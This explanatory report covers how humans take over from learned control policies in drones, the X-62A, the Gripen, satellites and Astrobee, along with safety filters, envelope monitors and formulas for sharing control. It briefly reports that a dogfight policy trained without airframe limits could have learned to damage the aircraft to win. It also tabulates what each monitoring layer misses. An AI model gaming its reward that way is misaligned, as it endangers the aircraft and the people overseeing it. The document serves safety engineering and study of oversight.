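# Human Override of Learned Control Policies in Aircraft, Spacecraft and Robots: Designs and Evidence on Safety

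## What does it mean to override a learned policy?

A learned policy is a function, usually a neural network, that turns sensor readings into control commands. Engineers train it, whereas they wrote the rules for older flight controllers by hand. Learned policies now fly drones, test aircraft and free-flying robots in orbit, usually with a person at hand who can stop, correct or replace their commands. An override, or takeover, is a period when the human's commands replace the policy's. The handback is the return of control to the policy afterwards.

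A switch on the remote control lets a person take over from a learned policy. It doesn't ensure that they will do so in time or that the flight will end better because of it, though people often treat these three questions as one.

### A drone, a platform and a trained network

Angelis, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Based Agile Landing on Turbulent Waters*, trained a neural network to land a four-rotor drone on a platform that rises, falls and tilts like a ship's deck. At each control step, the network receives distinctive points from the last two images taken by a downward-facing camera, the drone's velocity, orientation and rate of rotation at those two moments, and the previous command. It outputs the target roll, pitch and yaw angles and the total thrust, and a conventional controller drives the motors to achieve them. Hobbs and Li (2023) explain in *Safety, Trust, and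 Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* that control engineers call a policy a control law, and that they minimise a cost where reinforcement learning maximises a reward.

Angelis and colleagues trained the network by reinforcement learning, or trial and error. The drone flies in a simulator, and a formula scores every step. The score rises as the drone closes in on the platform, keeps it in view and, once near, matches its speed and tilt. Abrupt commands and crashes lower the score, and landing adds a bonus that is larger for faster landings. After each batch of flights, the algorithm adjusts the network's weights to make high-scoring commands more likely. Training ran for a hundred million steps. The platform stood still at first, then tilted, then heaved, with the heave increased each time the success rate was high enough.

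Imitation learning uses demonstrations instead of a score. A skilled pilot flies the task many times, and training adjusts the network until its commands match the pilot's in the same situations.

Either way, there is reason to expect the policy to fly well only in situations like those it was trained on. For the landing drone, that means a platform that tilts up to 30 degrees, heaves with an amplitude of up to 5 metres and goes through at most one full oscillation every two seconds. A platform that tilts much further is unlike anything in the training, or "out of distribution". The network still returns four numbers in the usual format and at the usual rate, with nothing to mark them as a bad guess. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a thesis on robots in general, describes how subtle changes can cause such failures abruptly and without clear warning. Imitation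 has a further problem, since a small error takes the drone to a place where the pilot never was and the recordings offer no guidance. A low error on recorded demonstrations therefore does not guarantee success in flight, and Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) make the same point about robots of all kinds in *Physical AI*. Their survey cites a test on simulated robot arms in which changes to the camera cut one policy's success rate from 95.3% to 16.8%. The test did not involve aircraft, but a drone that steers by camera depends on its view in a similar way.

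### Four places where a person can act

Engineers distinguish a human in the loop, whose input or consent the system needs to act, from a human on the loop, who watches a system that acts by itself and may step in. Hobbs and Li recommend a human in the loop for slow, separate decisions such as planning a trajectory, and a human on the loop where human decisions would come too late. Landing on the moving platform is a case for a human on the loop, because at the fastest motion in the training the platform goes from its lowest to its highest point in one second, too fast for anyone to approve thrust commands one by one.

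So a person who wants a say has to find another place to put it. There are four.

The earliest is the plan. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) describes a research programme, STARS, on satellites that fly around another satellite to inspect it. In its prototype interface, the operator states a preference, such as saving fuel over saving time, looks at several predicted trajectories, and then picks one or substitutes a plan made by hand. For the drone, the plan would be the choice of platform and approach path.

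A human can also choose the policy's mode and set its limits. The STARS operator chooses among networks that the team trained beforehand with different priorities, so that some use less fuel and others are more aggressive. The operator also sets bounds, such as a minimum distance from other spacecraft. Runtime assurance, an automatic monitor that passes safe commands through and changes or replaces unsafe ones, then enforces these bounds. The STARS team reports that once the operator has selected a network, few opportunities remain to direct specific actions in real time.

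A person can also share control with the policy, which means that their commands are combined at the same moment instead of taking turns. In *Reinforcement Learning for Shared Autonomy Drone Landings*, Backman, Kulić and Chung (2022) built a drone that flies at the simple average of the pilot's and the policy's commanded velocities. The policy share, w, is the weight from 0 to 1 on the policy's command, so w is 0.5 on this drone. Averaging is one of several arbitration rules, the formulas that determine which command or mixture of commands the vehicle executes.

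The last place is the full takeover, in which w drops to 0 until the policy gets control back. In STARS, the operator takes over by sending scripted commands to the spacecraft when the network's performance is unacceptable. With the landing drone, a supervisor (the person who watches the policy and may override it) would take the sticks and fly.

A human can override a system at several of these places, and STARS allows it at three. The demands on the human differ a good deal from place to place. Approving a trajectory takes judgement, and the human has time for it, but a human taking over two metres above a heaving deck has almost no time to think.

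### Why a human stands behind the network

Part of the answer is that nobody can yet prove that such a network is safe. Engineers can read every weight in it, but Hobbs and Li note that the weights interact in such complex ways that the network can in effect be inspected only through its inputs and outputs. They put the reliability requirement for civil avionics at a catastrophic fault rate on the order of 10⁻⁹. Testing does not come close to demonstrating that rate. Gao and colleagues give a standard rule that n trials without a failure show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Angelis and colleagues flew more than 400 real-world trials. By that rule, 400 trials without a failure would show only that the failure rate was below about one in 130 landings.

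Mathematical proof works on small cases. The STARS team, working with researchers at Stanford, proved that a network docking one satellite with another in two dimensions would always dock eventually and never arrive too fast, from any starting point in a bounded region. The team calls this both the state of the art and the limit of current methods, which can handle only a few inputs, a few outputs and simple dynamics. The landing network takes in up to 25 image points per frame, each with 64 numbers attached. For policies of that size, *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) points to monitoring during operation, which scales better but gives weaker guarantees. When the monitor detects an error, it can halt the policy so that a user can step in and handle situations that the proofs and tests did not cover.

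A second reason for human override, which has little to do with safety, is that the human often has information the policy lacks. Backman and colleagues argue that a fully autonomous drone cannot change its goal in response to events that its sensors miss and its designers did not foresee. For example, the pilot may know that the drone should go to the left-hand platform today, even if the policy flies better.

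Human override works as a safety measure only if the supervisor sees that the policy is failing, acts while there is still time, and then flies better than the policy would have. A drawback is that supervisors sometimes take over from a policy that was doing fine.

Some invented numbers show how unnecessary overrides can cancel out the benefit of rescues. Suppose a policy crashes a drone in 20 of 1,000 landings. Its supervisor notices 80% of the coming crashes, takes over in time in 80% of those cases, and lands safely in 80% of those takeovers, which saves about 10 drones. The supervisor also takes over in 5% of the 980 landings that would have gone well and crashes in one in five of them, which loses about 10 drones. The crash rate therefore barely changes, even though the supervisor saves about half of the failing landings.

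### How to tell whether the human helped

Success and safety are different measures. Angelis and colleagues count a landing as a success when the drone is within a metre of the platform's centre horizontally and 20 centimetres vertically, tilted less than 10 degrees from the platform and moving at less than 1.5 metres per second relative to it. A flight fails if the contact force exceeds 10 newtons or the drone drifts more than 10 metres away. Flights that neither succeed nor fail before time runs out are timeouts, so a drone that hovers the whole time has no crashes but also no successes.

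Success rates from different papers are rarely directly comparable, partly because the papers use different thresholds. In some of their tests, Backman and colleagues required touchdown below 0.2 metres per second horizontally and 0.6 vertically, so a landing that passes in one paper could fail in the other.

Even with good measures, the result depends on which conditions a study compares. Backman and colleagues had 28 people land a real drone on one of nine platforms while standing about 11 metres behind the middle one, in lighting that made depth hard to judge. Participants succeeded in 51.4% of landings without help and in 98.2% when their inputs were averaged with the policy's. This is strong evidence that the policy helps the human. The study doesn't show whether human input improves on the policy alone, because it had no condition in which the policy was told the target and then landed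 by itself. In the team's simulations, assisted landings came out about equally well whatever the simulated pilot's skill, which suggests that the pilot chose the platform and the policy did most of the flying.

The remedy is a three-arm comparison, an experiment that measures the human alone, the policy alone and the two together on the same task. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran one on Lunar Lander, a video game in which a small craft must come down between two flags. The policy could not observe the flags and had to infer the site from the pilot's inputs. One of their simulated pilots flew well except that it was slow to change its commands:

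| Who flies | Landed on target | Crashed | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow pilot alone | 15.0% | 75.0% | 10.0% |
| Policy alone | 2.6% | 15.6% | 81.8% |
| Both together | 28.7% | 18.6% | 52.7% |

The last row shows a large gain in safety over the first, but compared with the policy alone, the team reached the target far more often and crashed slightly more. The difference in crashes is small here, but Reddy and colleagues found the same pattern with 12 human players, whose teams with the policy both succeeded and crashed significantly more often than the policy alone. This does not necessarily mean that the humans were a hazard. A policy without access to the landing site's location seldom lands there, and some of the extra crashes may come from attempting to. But a supervisor added to prevent crashes needs to make them less frequent than they are with the policy alone.

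*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a review of many experiments, names the two standards. A human-AI team achieves augmentation when it beats the human alone, and synergy when it beats both the human alone and the AI alone. An update from this month, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 comparisons from experiments with generative AI. Teams beat humans alone by about half a standard deviation. Only 171 of the comparisons included the AI alone, which is needed to test for synergy, and in those the team did about a third of a standard deviation worse than the better of the two partners. None of this research concerns vehicles, and the effect varied widely between experiments, so it can't be used to predict results for drones.

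An experiment that compares three conditions also needs many flights. Gao and colleagues calculate that distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 independent trials per policy, at the usual standards of significance and power. Reddy and colleagues also tested their method on a real drone, with four people who flew 20 episodes in each condition.

A third measure is the intervention rate, the share of time or of episodes in which the human is in control. Reports should state which share they use, because the two can differ widely. A pilot who takes the sticks for the last three seconds of every thirty-second landing has an intervention rate of 10% by time and 100% by episode. A low rate does not prove safety, because it may reflect either a reliable policy or a supervisor who missed the failures.

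Takeovers also make success rates harder to interpret. Recording a rescued landing as a plain success credits the policy with the human's flying, while recording it as a failure hides the rescue. Gao and colleagues therefore ask that episodes completed with human help remain distinguishable from those completed without it. Suppose that of 100 landings, 80 end well without a takeover, 15 end well after one, and 5 end in a crash without a takeover. Human and policy together succeeded 95 times. The policy succeeded alone 80 times, and we can't tell from the log how many of the other 15 landings it would have completed by itself, so its solo success rate in those flights is between 80% and 95%. If it is 95%, the takeovers prevented no failures. Flying the policy alone under the same conditions, in simulation if a crash would be an unacceptable risk, would measure its solo success rate directly.

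## How do aircraft and spacecraft flown by neural networks let a human take over?

A human takes over a full-size aircraft from a neural network by switching the control surfaces from the network's commands to the human's. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) examines how this switch could go wrong in Have Leash, a hypothetical flight test of a system that had not yet been built. A network trained by reinforcement learning would fly a wingman aircraft up to a crewed lead aircraft and hold formation with it. The wingman would be either the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to test new flight controllers, or a similarly equipped Learjet. It would carry at least a test engineer, who would turn the network on for each planned manoeuvre and off afterwards, and a safety pilot,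 who could take control at any time.

### The path from the network to the control surfaces

The network takes in the position and motion of both aircraft and outputs a desired pitch, roll, speed and yaw. This command goes to a safety filter, a form of runtime assurance. If the command would keep the wingman at a safe distance from the lead and inside the test area, the filter passes it on unchanged. Otherwise, the filter sends the nearest command that meets both conditions.

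The filtered command then reaches the control selector, a switch whose other input carries the safety pilot's commands. The pilot supplies these continuously, even while the network is flying, so that the selector can switch to them at any time.

An envelope protection monitor controls the switch. It compares measurements such as speed, sideslip, g-load and angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) with fixed limits. These limits are tighter than what the aircraft can withstand, which leaves the pilot room to recover. If the aircraft crosses a limit or the pilot asks for control, the monitor switches to the pilot's commands.

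Hobbs and colleagues went through signals between these parts and asked what would happen if each one were wrong, missing, early or late. The parts back one another up, but each has blind spots:

| Part | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Nothing, though training can make risky commands rarer | Situations unlike its training |
| Safety filter | Commands that lead to a collision with the lead or out of the test area | The lead's jet wash, a wrong position report, a boundary that someone typed in wrongly |
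| Envelope monitor | Too much speed, g-load, angle of attack and the like | A collision course flown smoothly within the limits |
| Control selector | A missing signal from the filter | A command in the right format that is unsafe |
| Safety pilot | Jet wash, other traffic, instrument readings that don't match the view outside | Whatever happens while the pilot is distracted, has lost sight of the lead or is unconscious |

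The network, the filter and the monitor all use the same aircraft position data, so one faulty sensor could cause errors in all three. The safety pilot can also look out of the window. The pilot's value in this design therefore comes more from having a separate source of information than from reacting quickly.

That only works if the safety pilot can see the lead, so the team wants the network to fly in a way that a human can supervise. Within 500 feet of the lead horizontally, the wingman should stay at or below the lead's altitude, which keeps the lead in the safety pilot's view, and keep its nose at least 50 feet behind the lead's tail. Between 100 and 300 feet away, it should close at less than 10 feet per second. Even at that limit, it would take ten seconds to cover the last 100 feet, a long time in formation flying. These are soft constraints. Training penalises the network for breaking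 them, but the filter does not enforce them, and the safety pilot decides whether a breach warrants a takeover.

When something fails, the design gives the pilot control of the aircraft. The selector switches to the pilot if it has a fault or if the filter's signal stops. If the monitor detects a fault in itself, it should also order a switch to the pilot and warn the pilot of the fault.

This last default matters because the pilot's request for control runs through the monitor. A monitor that froze without detecting its own fault could block both the automatic and the manual takeover. Hobbs and colleagues list the failure to pass on a pilot's request as a hazard, but their remedy, the default plus a warning, covers only faults that the monitor detects. They also want the pilot's commands to reach the selector by redundant paths, probably two to four. These paths protect the commands but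 do not help if the selector never receives the order to use them.

A wrong status light could be as dangerous as a broken switch. If the display shows that the network is flying when the pilot is in control, the aircraft may fly on with nobody steering. If it shows that the pilot is in control when the network is flying, the pilot pulls on a stick that has no effect, which is alarming enough that the crew may call off the flight.

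Each of these defaults ultimately returns control to a pilot, who can also fail. The team's list of hazards includes pilots losing consciousness under high g-loads, and a manoeuvre can wear the pilot down even if it stays within every limit. The remedies are fairly weak. Pilots should assess their health before the flight and end the test early if they suspect they are impaired. A pilot who has passed out cannot end the test, and switching control to them would be the wrong response.

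Needless takeovers are also a problem, although on a test flight they mostly just lose data. The pilot may step in because they don't know how close to the edge the filter is designed to let the network fly, so the team wants the filter's and the monitor's limits in the briefing before every test. The monitor can also switch needlessly when noisy measurements make an aircraft near a limit appear to be over it. A wider gap between the filter's limits and the monitor's would prevent many of these switches, but would shrink the region in which the network can be tested. The right width was still undecided. The analysis doesn't estimate how often any of these failures would occur, and the team describes its detailed requirements as work in progress.

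### The X-62A's flights

The X-62A is a test aircraft for experimental controllers. In the late 1990s, long before a neural network flew it, its engineers showed that a set of "safety trips" could protect the aircraft from these controllers. According to the aviation publication The Air Current, the trips monitor more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches a limit, a trip disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and then transfers control to the safety pilot.

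The order of these steps matters because the pilot receives an aircraft that is already recovering. Bill Gray, the Test Pilot School's chief test pilot, told The Air Current that after a trip "you have to almost take a breath for a second", because things still look bad before they slowly improve. A pilot who grabbed the stick immediately might only interfere with the recovery. When the school upgraded the aircraft in 2022 to run learned policies, it did not change the trips. Gray said every AI test flight had counted as low risk, meaning no riskier than ordinary F-16 flying.

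The first such flights took place in December 2022, some of them under the Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) describes how software from four developers flew an aircraft against simulated opponents, with a safety pilot aboard to take control if anything went wrong. The team had no major problems, but the aircraft behaved differently in some ways than it had in simulation.

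In 2023 the X-62A flew dogfights under AI control against real F-16s with human pilots, coming within 2,000 feet of them at 1,200 miles per hour. Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that the safety pilots could disengage the AI independently but never had to use the safety switch during the dogfights. Ryan Hefron, DARPA's manager for the programme, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* that pilots had not had to take control in the earlier test flights either. He would not say who won the dogfights because the results were classified.

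Hefron also said that the simulations in which the AI learned to fight, and consistently beat human pilots, at first had no rules against overloading the airframe. The team added them before the real flights. Without these rules, training would not have discouraged the policy from damaging the aircraft to win, which shows why the other layers are needed.

More recent tests have kept the same arrangement. In February 2026 Lockheed Martin announced Have Remy, a project in which an AI agent from its Skunk Works division flew the X-62A through missile-evasion manoeuvres near the limits of the aircraft's permitted flight envelope. The Aviationist, a military aviation news site, reports that the project covered more than 100 test points, with test pilots aboard to disengage the agent. A test point is one planned manoeuvre or condition, so there were presumably far fewer flights. SlashGear's *How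 The US Air Force Is Training Its Missile-Dodging AI 'Pilots'*, a less specialised source, adds that the pilots took off themselves and then used a tablet to hand control to the AI.

Have Remy also included software that compares an agent's behavior in the air with its behavior in simulation. This comparison could one day give the safety pilot a reason to take over before the aircraft nears any limit. Lockheed reported that the school's students gave feedback on the software, but there is no evidence yet that it improves takeovers.

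D'Urso's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (2026) reports that the X-62 VISTA made 27 AI-controlled intercepts in eight flights in April 2026. The agent steered using data from an infrared sensor on the aircraft, and Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) identifies the target as a live T-38 jet. A real sensor can lose or misplace its target, a source of error that is absent with simulated opponents. A second project that month tested safety rules that keep the aircraft within operational limits set by its users, according to *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, EIN Presswire's repost of the Air Force's announcement.

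### Why an unused switch is weak evidence

The safety switch went unused, but the flights do not show that the AI was safe or that the safety pilots were unnecessary.

The main problem is the small number of flights. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports 21 flights before the dogfights, while Kohler gives 21 as the total. Even if a human needed to take over in one flight out of 200, which would be a terrible rate for an airliner, there would be a 90% chance that none of 21 flights required it. If none did, an excellent safety pilot and one who always reacts too late would have the same record of no takeovers and no crashes.

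For 21 flights, the 3/n rule from Gao and colleagues gives an upper bound of roughly one needed takeover in seven flights. Even that bound is optimistic, because the flights were not repeated trials of one system. Over the course of the flights, the team that ran them made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software and switched between AI agents.

The pilot's switch is only one way to end the network's control; automatic safety trips can also do it. Kohler reports that the pilots did not use their switches but does not say how often the trips fired. If the trips fired occasionally, the AI did need to be overridden, and the automatic system acted before the pilot did. If they never fired, the flights stayed well inside the limits, which reflects well on the policy and the test planning but provides no evidence of how well a takeover works.

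The safety pilots and the trips probably made the flights possible, whether or not anyone used the override, because the Air Force would probably not have let an unproven network fly at a crewed fighter without them. Gray called the agents "completely unproven robots" and considered it hugely important that the trips had stayed as they were. This benefited the test programme, but it does not show that a takeover would have come in time or ended well.

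To measure how well a safety pilot takes over, testers have to make the policy fail on purpose. The Have Leash plan includes a similar method for the safety filter. In some of its tests, a scripted controller would replace the network so that the team can test the filter without waiting for the network to make a mistake. The same method would work for pilots. A script could steer toward a limit without warning the safety pilot when, with a simulated lead aircraft in place of a real one. The crew would record whether the pilot noticed, how long the takeover took and how much room was left.

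An easier method is to record what the automatic protection would have done. On Have Raider, an earlier project with a conventional controller on the same aircraft, a collision avoidance system logged when it would have started a recovery, while the human safety pilot remained responsible for avoiding collisions. Hobbs and colleagues mention this as a difference between the two projects, but researchers could also use such a log to count how often the pilot acted before the system would have, after it would have, or without need.

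### An agent on a production fighter

The nearest European counterpart is Centaur, an AI agent developed by the German company Helsing and flown by Saab on a Gripen E fighter. TWZ's *Saab's Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025) describes three flights between 28 May and 3 June 2025. On the third, Centaur flew against a crewed Gripen D at long range, manoeuvring the aircraft on its own and cueing the pilot when to fire simulated weapons. The pilot therefore supervised the flying (on the loop) and decided whether to fire (in the loop). In some runs, the team also cut off data from outside command-and-control systems to test how well the agent performed without it.

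The trade site Airframer reports that a safety pilot was on standby, and Saab's Johan Segertoft says the pilot is still the commander of the aircraft. TWZ describes the engagements in some detail but doesn't explain how the pilot disconnects the agent, so the takeover is hard to compare with the X-62A's.

The Gripen E allows rapid software updates that stay completely separate from the flight control system, according to European Security & Defence's *Saab flies Gripen E with AI* (2025). Saab says this is why the Centaur agent can fly outside military test ranges and without a special experimental aircraft. This separation should prevent a bug in the agent from damaging the controls that the pilot gets back. However, the agent can still send a bad command through the proper channel, and the pilot may be slower to notice it while using the freed attention for other tasks, as Saab intends.

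### Satellites with the operator on the ground

A satellite has no safety pilot aboard, so its operator must send commands from a ground station over a radio link that may be slow or unavailable. STARS, the US Air Force's satellite inspection programme, therefore gives operators most of their influence before and between manoeuvres. Hobbs and colleagues had hoped that, while the network was flying the satellite, operators could change the balance between goals such as saving fuel and finishing quickly. The method was not mature enough, so operators could only choose a network that had already been trained.

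The safety filter leaves operators more freedom. In the prototype interface, they can rank the filter's constraints by dragging them, type in limits, and switch individual constraints on or off. The constraints cover, for example, distance from the other satellite, speed, battery charge, temperature and keeping sensitive sensors pointed away from the Sun. A timeline shows when the filter changed a command and why. A run of changes could be an early sign that the network is in a situation outside its training, which the team wants operators to recognise.

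This freedom is risky because the operator could switch off the wrong constraint. On the X-62A, by contrast, Gray's team treated the safety trips as off-limits. A satellite operator probably needs more freedom to change the settings, because one inspection may call for a closer approach or a different fuel budget than the last. The filter's protection then depends on how well the operator chooses those settings.

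In a full takeover, the operator sends scripted commands instead of steering by hand in real time. This would be a poor way to save a fighter, but it suits a satellite better because some orbits stay safe without steering. One STARS constraint requires that if the inspecting satellite loses its thrusters, its natural motion must not carry it into the other satellite for an extended period. Another part of the programme uses closed elliptical paths around the other satellite, which the inspector can follow without fuel until its operator sends commands.

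Hobbs and colleagues based the interface on established advice about trust in automation but left studies with operators to future work, so it is unknown whether operators would choose sensible limits, notice trouble and send the right script. The mission was hypothetical, and the programme's laboratory used small drones in place of satellites.

Spacecraft can also require human approval during an approach. Some cargo ships bound for the International Space Station stop at fixed points on the way in, and controllers on the ground approve each next leg. Conventional software flies these ships, but the same procedure would work with a learned docking policy.

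If the link fails, a spacecraft that needs approval to pass each stopping point waits at the next one, instead of continuing as it would with only a stop button. The policy can still fail between stopping points, after the operator has approved the move, so the spacecraft also needs an onboard system that can end the approach by itself.

### Two learned controllers in orbit

The Astrobee test on the Space Station used such an automatic stop. Astrobee is a cube-shaped robot, about 30 centimetres across, that uses fans to move around inside the station. On 27 May 2025 a learned policy flew it for about seven minutes. Chapin, Stewart and colleagues (2025) believe this was the first use of reinforcement learning to control a free-flying robot in space (*Autonomous Planning In-space Assembly Reinforcement-learning free-flYer (APIARY) International Space Station Astrobee Testing*). The policy's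 neural network replaced only the part of NASA's software that calculates force and torque.

Stewart, Chapin and colleagues (2025), in *Crossing the Sim2Real Gap Between Simulation and Ground Testing to Space Deployment*, counted a simulated manoeuvre as a success if the robot came within 10 centimetres and 20 degrees of its target. With the robot's normal mass, the policy that later flew on the station succeeded about 92% of the time, so some kind of failure in orbit was to be expected.

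On the first attempt to dock, the robot's position error grew beyond the thresholds the team had set for the learned policy. The on-board software detected this and switched to NASA's conventional controller, which held the robot in place. A human operator then started a second attempt, again under the learned policy, and the robot docked.

This division of work is sensible because the computer made the urgent decision to stop and left the human to decide whether to try again, which could wait. The robot also lost no precision by switching to the conventional controller, which ended an undocking closer to its target in simulation. Chapin and colleagues found the learned policy less accurate in orbit as well. A team that uses a learned policy because it outperforms the conventional controller could lose performance by switching.

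Replacing a learned policy with a conventional controller solves the problem only if the policy caused it. The team could not establish why the docking failed but suspects localisation, the robot's estimate of where it is. The conventional controller also needs that estimate to hold a position. If the estimate had been badly wrong for longer, the controller might have held the robot in the wrong place or pushed it into something.

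The second docking took place during a loss of signal and no astronaut was assisting the robot, so the on-board error check was probably the only protection left. One failed docking and one recovery show that the mechanism can work in orbit, but they are too few to show how often it would work.

*LeLaR* (2025) reports what its developers believe is the first AI-based controller to orient a spacecraft in orbit by itself. The controller was trained entirely in simulation, then turned a free-flying satellite to face given directions. The satellite kept its conventional controller, which flew a series of six manoeuvres on 15 December 2025, so a tested alternative was still aboard.

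The learned controller tended to send more aggressive commands to the satellite's actuators than the conventional one. This caused no concern in the manoeuvres flown, but an operator who watched only whether the satellite ended up pointing the right way could easily overlook it. On a longer mission, a supervisor might want limits on the commands as well as on where the satellite points.

### What the rules ask for

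Under NASA's human-rating requirements, a spacecraft that carries people for the agency must let its crew manually override higher-level software and automation. The crew must also be able to steer by hand, except during part of the climb through the atmosphere. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration's Part 107 requires small drones to have a remote pilot who can direct the aircraft to comply with the rules. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's guidance on machine learning classifies systems by how much authority the human keeps, from tools that only assist a pilot to systems that act without supervision.

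NASA requires a crew override except where switching to manual control would itself cause a catastrophe. The Have Leash analysis includes a similar case, in which the pilot is unconscious. A takeover can be more dangerous than leaving the machine in control, and a design that always defaults to the human does not account for this danger.

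## How can a human and a policy share control at the same time?

On the X-62A and Astrobee, one controller flies at a time, and a switch determines which. In shared control, the human and the policy both send commands at every step, and an arbitration rule combines them. Researchers developed most of these rules on robot arms and in the Lunar Lander game, but the same formulas can work on a drone's commands.

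### Mixing the two commands

The simplest rule takes a weighted average:

executed command = w × policy's command + (1 − w) × human's command

A human and a policy can share control through a weighted average of their commands, in which the policy's command has weight w and the human's has weight 1 − w. Dragan and Srinivasa call this policy blending in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation* (2012). For example, if a drone's pilot commands 2 metres per second to the left, the policy commands 1 metre per second downward and w is 0.25, the drone moves left at 1.5 metres per second and descends at 0.25 metres per second.

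The policy's weight, w, can change from moment to moment, so the formula also covers a full takeover. In *SAPS*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a version for a robot arm in which w is 0 while the human's command exceeds a tiny threshold and 1 otherwise, so letting go of the stick returns control to the policy. Their fixed mixing is the same, except that w is 0.5 while the human moves the stick.

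Some commands, such as opening or closing a gripper, have no halfway point, so Zhou and colleagues left the gripper out of the average. The user can toggle it at any time, and on the real arm the policy can't change it back for five seconds. A drone's motor cut-off would need a similar exception.

With fixed mixing, the stick feels weak whenever the policy commands the opposite direction. Suppose the pilot and the policy can each command at most 1 metre per second, and the policy commands full speed to the right. With w at 0.5, a pilot who pushes the stick fully left only brings the drone to a standstill. Dragan and Srinivasa proved that some other command will get the user out of a standstill, unless the policy exactly cancels every possible command, or has all the weight and commands no movement. In this example, however, the pilot can move the drone up or down but still can't make it go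 left.

In the robot-arm study, users found fixed mixing no easier than working unaided. On a workload scale from 0 to 100, they rated fixed mixing at 53, unaided control at 49 and takeover at 32. The probable reason, according to Zhou and colleagues, is that one of the simulated tasks required users to keep moving against the policy.

The policy needs a goal to choose its command, and the mixing formula doesn't supply one. Zhou's team gave their policy the goal in a written instruction. When the robot isn't told the goal, Dragan and Srinivasa have it predict the goal from the user's movements so far, by calculating how large a detour those movements would be on the way to each possible goal.

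Suppose a pilot has flown 6 metres. Platform A was 10 metres from the start and is now 6 metres away, so reaching it this way takes 12 metres, a detour of 2 metres. Platform B was 14 metres from the start and is now 8 metres away, so there is no detour. The pilot is nearer to A but is probably going to B. In a simple version of the formula, a goal's probability falls exponentially with the length of the detour. If that length is measured in metres and both platforms were equally likely beforehand, the probability of B is 88%.

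The weight can then increase with the robot's confidence in its prediction. One measure of confidence is 1 − d/D, where d is the distance to the predicted goal and D is a cut-off beyond which confidence is zero. With D at 10 metres, confidence is 0.2 at 8 metres and 0.8 at 2 metres. If w equals the confidence, the pilot feels a stronger pull towards the platform as the drone gets closer. When the prediction is wrong, the pull is strongest just before the drone lands in the wrong place. In a later paper, *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (2013), Dragan and Srinivasa conclude from a user study that the weight should also depend on the robot's confidence in the user, and on who the user is.

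If a policy's share of control depends on its confidence about the human's goal, it gives little help while the goal is unclear, though help may still be possible then. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017) points out that if two candidate goals both lie ahead, moving forward is useful for either.

### How two safe commands make a collision

Mixing can fail even when the goal is known. Suppose an obstacle lies dead ahead, and the human steers 20 degrees to the left of it while the policy steers 20 degrees to the right at the same speed. Either command alone would clear it. With w at 0.5, the sideways parts cancel and the drone flies straight toward the obstacle at 94% of the commanded speed (the cosine of 20 degrees is 0.94).

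A small change in w doesn't fix this. If the obstacle blocks 15 degrees on each side, the mixture clears it only when w is below about 0.13 or above about 0.87, which gives either the human or the policy nearly full control.

*Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (2015) proves that mixing the human's and the policy's commands is in general not the best method when safety, efficiency and agreement with the operator all count. Trautman (2016), in *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control*, traces the problem with mixing to an assumption that the human and the policy each have only one possible future. In *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2020), an automated search of simulations found collisions even with a nearly optimal simulated human, because the human and the robot sometimes headed for opposite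 sides of an obstacle. Mixing is still one of the most widely used methods, according to *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (2026).

Trautman's alternative compares several possible futures for both the human and the policy and picks the most probable combination. If the policy's second-best route also goes left, the drone can take it, which respects the human's choice and avoids the obstacle. He proves that this method is optimal, but only relative to a probability model of how the human, the vehicle and everything around them will move. Nobody has that full model in advance, and his 2016 comparisons with mixing are thought experiments.

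A simpler fix is a safeguard that ignores unsafe human commands. It would not help with this obstacle unless it checked the mixture, because the human's command is safe and only the mixture is dangerous. It can also overrule a human who knows something the sensors miss. In one of Trautman's examples, an operator hears a lift arriving and steers a robot towards the waiting crowd, knowing that people are about to board and clear the way. The safeguard ignores the command and sends the robot to the edge of the hallway, where the boarding crowd hems it in.

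### Mixing by agreement

Zhou and colleagues also tried a weight that depends on how well the two commands agree in direction:

w = 1 / (1 + exp(−6 cos θ))

Here θ is the angle between the human's command and the policy's. At 60 degrees, cos θ is 0.5, exp(−3) is about 0.05, and w is 1/1.05, or about 0.95. If both commands have the same speed, the rule gives these results:

| Angle between the commands | Policy share w | Change from the policy's course |
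|---|---|---|
| 30° | 0.99 | 0.2° |
| 60° | 0.95 | 2° |
| 90° | 0.50 | 45° |
| 120° | 0.05 | 117° |
| 150° | 0.01 | 150° |

The policy prevails unless the human's command conflicts strongly with its own, which makes fine corrections difficult. A pilot who pushes the stick 60 degrees to the left of the policy's course turns the drone by only about 2 degrees. The pilot would naturally push further left, and at around 90 degrees the drone swings over to the pilot's course.

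The formula also leaves out how hard the human pushes, so a light touch on the stick can cause hard braking. If the policy is flying forward at 2 metres per second and the pilot nudges the stick backward by 0.1, the angle is 180 degrees and w is almost 0. The commanded speed then drops from 2 metres per second forward to about 0.1 backward.

In the obstacle example, the commands are 40 degrees apart, so w is 0.99 and the drone passes safely on the policy's side, against the pilot's choice. But if the pilot and the policy each steer 45 degrees to opposite sides, their commands are 90 degrees apart, so w is 0.5 and the mixture again heads for the obstacle.

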